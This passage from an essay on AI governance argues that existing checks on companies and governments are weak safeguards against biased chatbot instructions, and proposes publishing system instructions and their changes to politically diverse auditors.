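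Chomsky answered that a police state can meet this condition if the police must obey the same harsh laws as everyone else. The condition would be just as weak a safeguard for AI, because the employees who write a chatbot's instructions are usually among its users already. Chomsky also noticed that rewards can have the same effect as censorship. A university that promotes only people who say what it approves of doesn't have to punish anyone. Similarly, a government could leave every chatbot legal and give its contracts only to developers whose models describe it favourably.

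Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* describes critics' worry that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control, which gives governments that use them unchecked power. A company that can change a chatbot's instructions overnight raises the same worry. Sunstein and Thaler argue that the freedom to reject a planner's choice makes a bad or badly motivated plan less dangerous. Their argument holds for a cafeteria, where customers can see the desserts at the end of the line, but that freedom gives people less protection against a biased writing assistant whose suggestions most of them consider balanced.

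Competition is a weak check while a few companies train their models on similar text, and Fisher and colleagues doubt that these companies will regulate themselves well enough. They also warn that American courts treat many decisions about content as protected speech, which limits what the US government can require. These limits have an advantage, because a government that could require balanced answers could also define balance to suit itself.

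Requiring openness seems safer than prescribing opinions. A law could make developers publish their chatbots' standing instructions and each change to them, and give access to several auditors chosen by different bodies, including ones that disagree politically. Developers would still decide what their chatbots say about nuclear power. But if a chatbot's answer changed the week before a vote on the subject, journalists, opposition parties and rival companies could find out and ask why.
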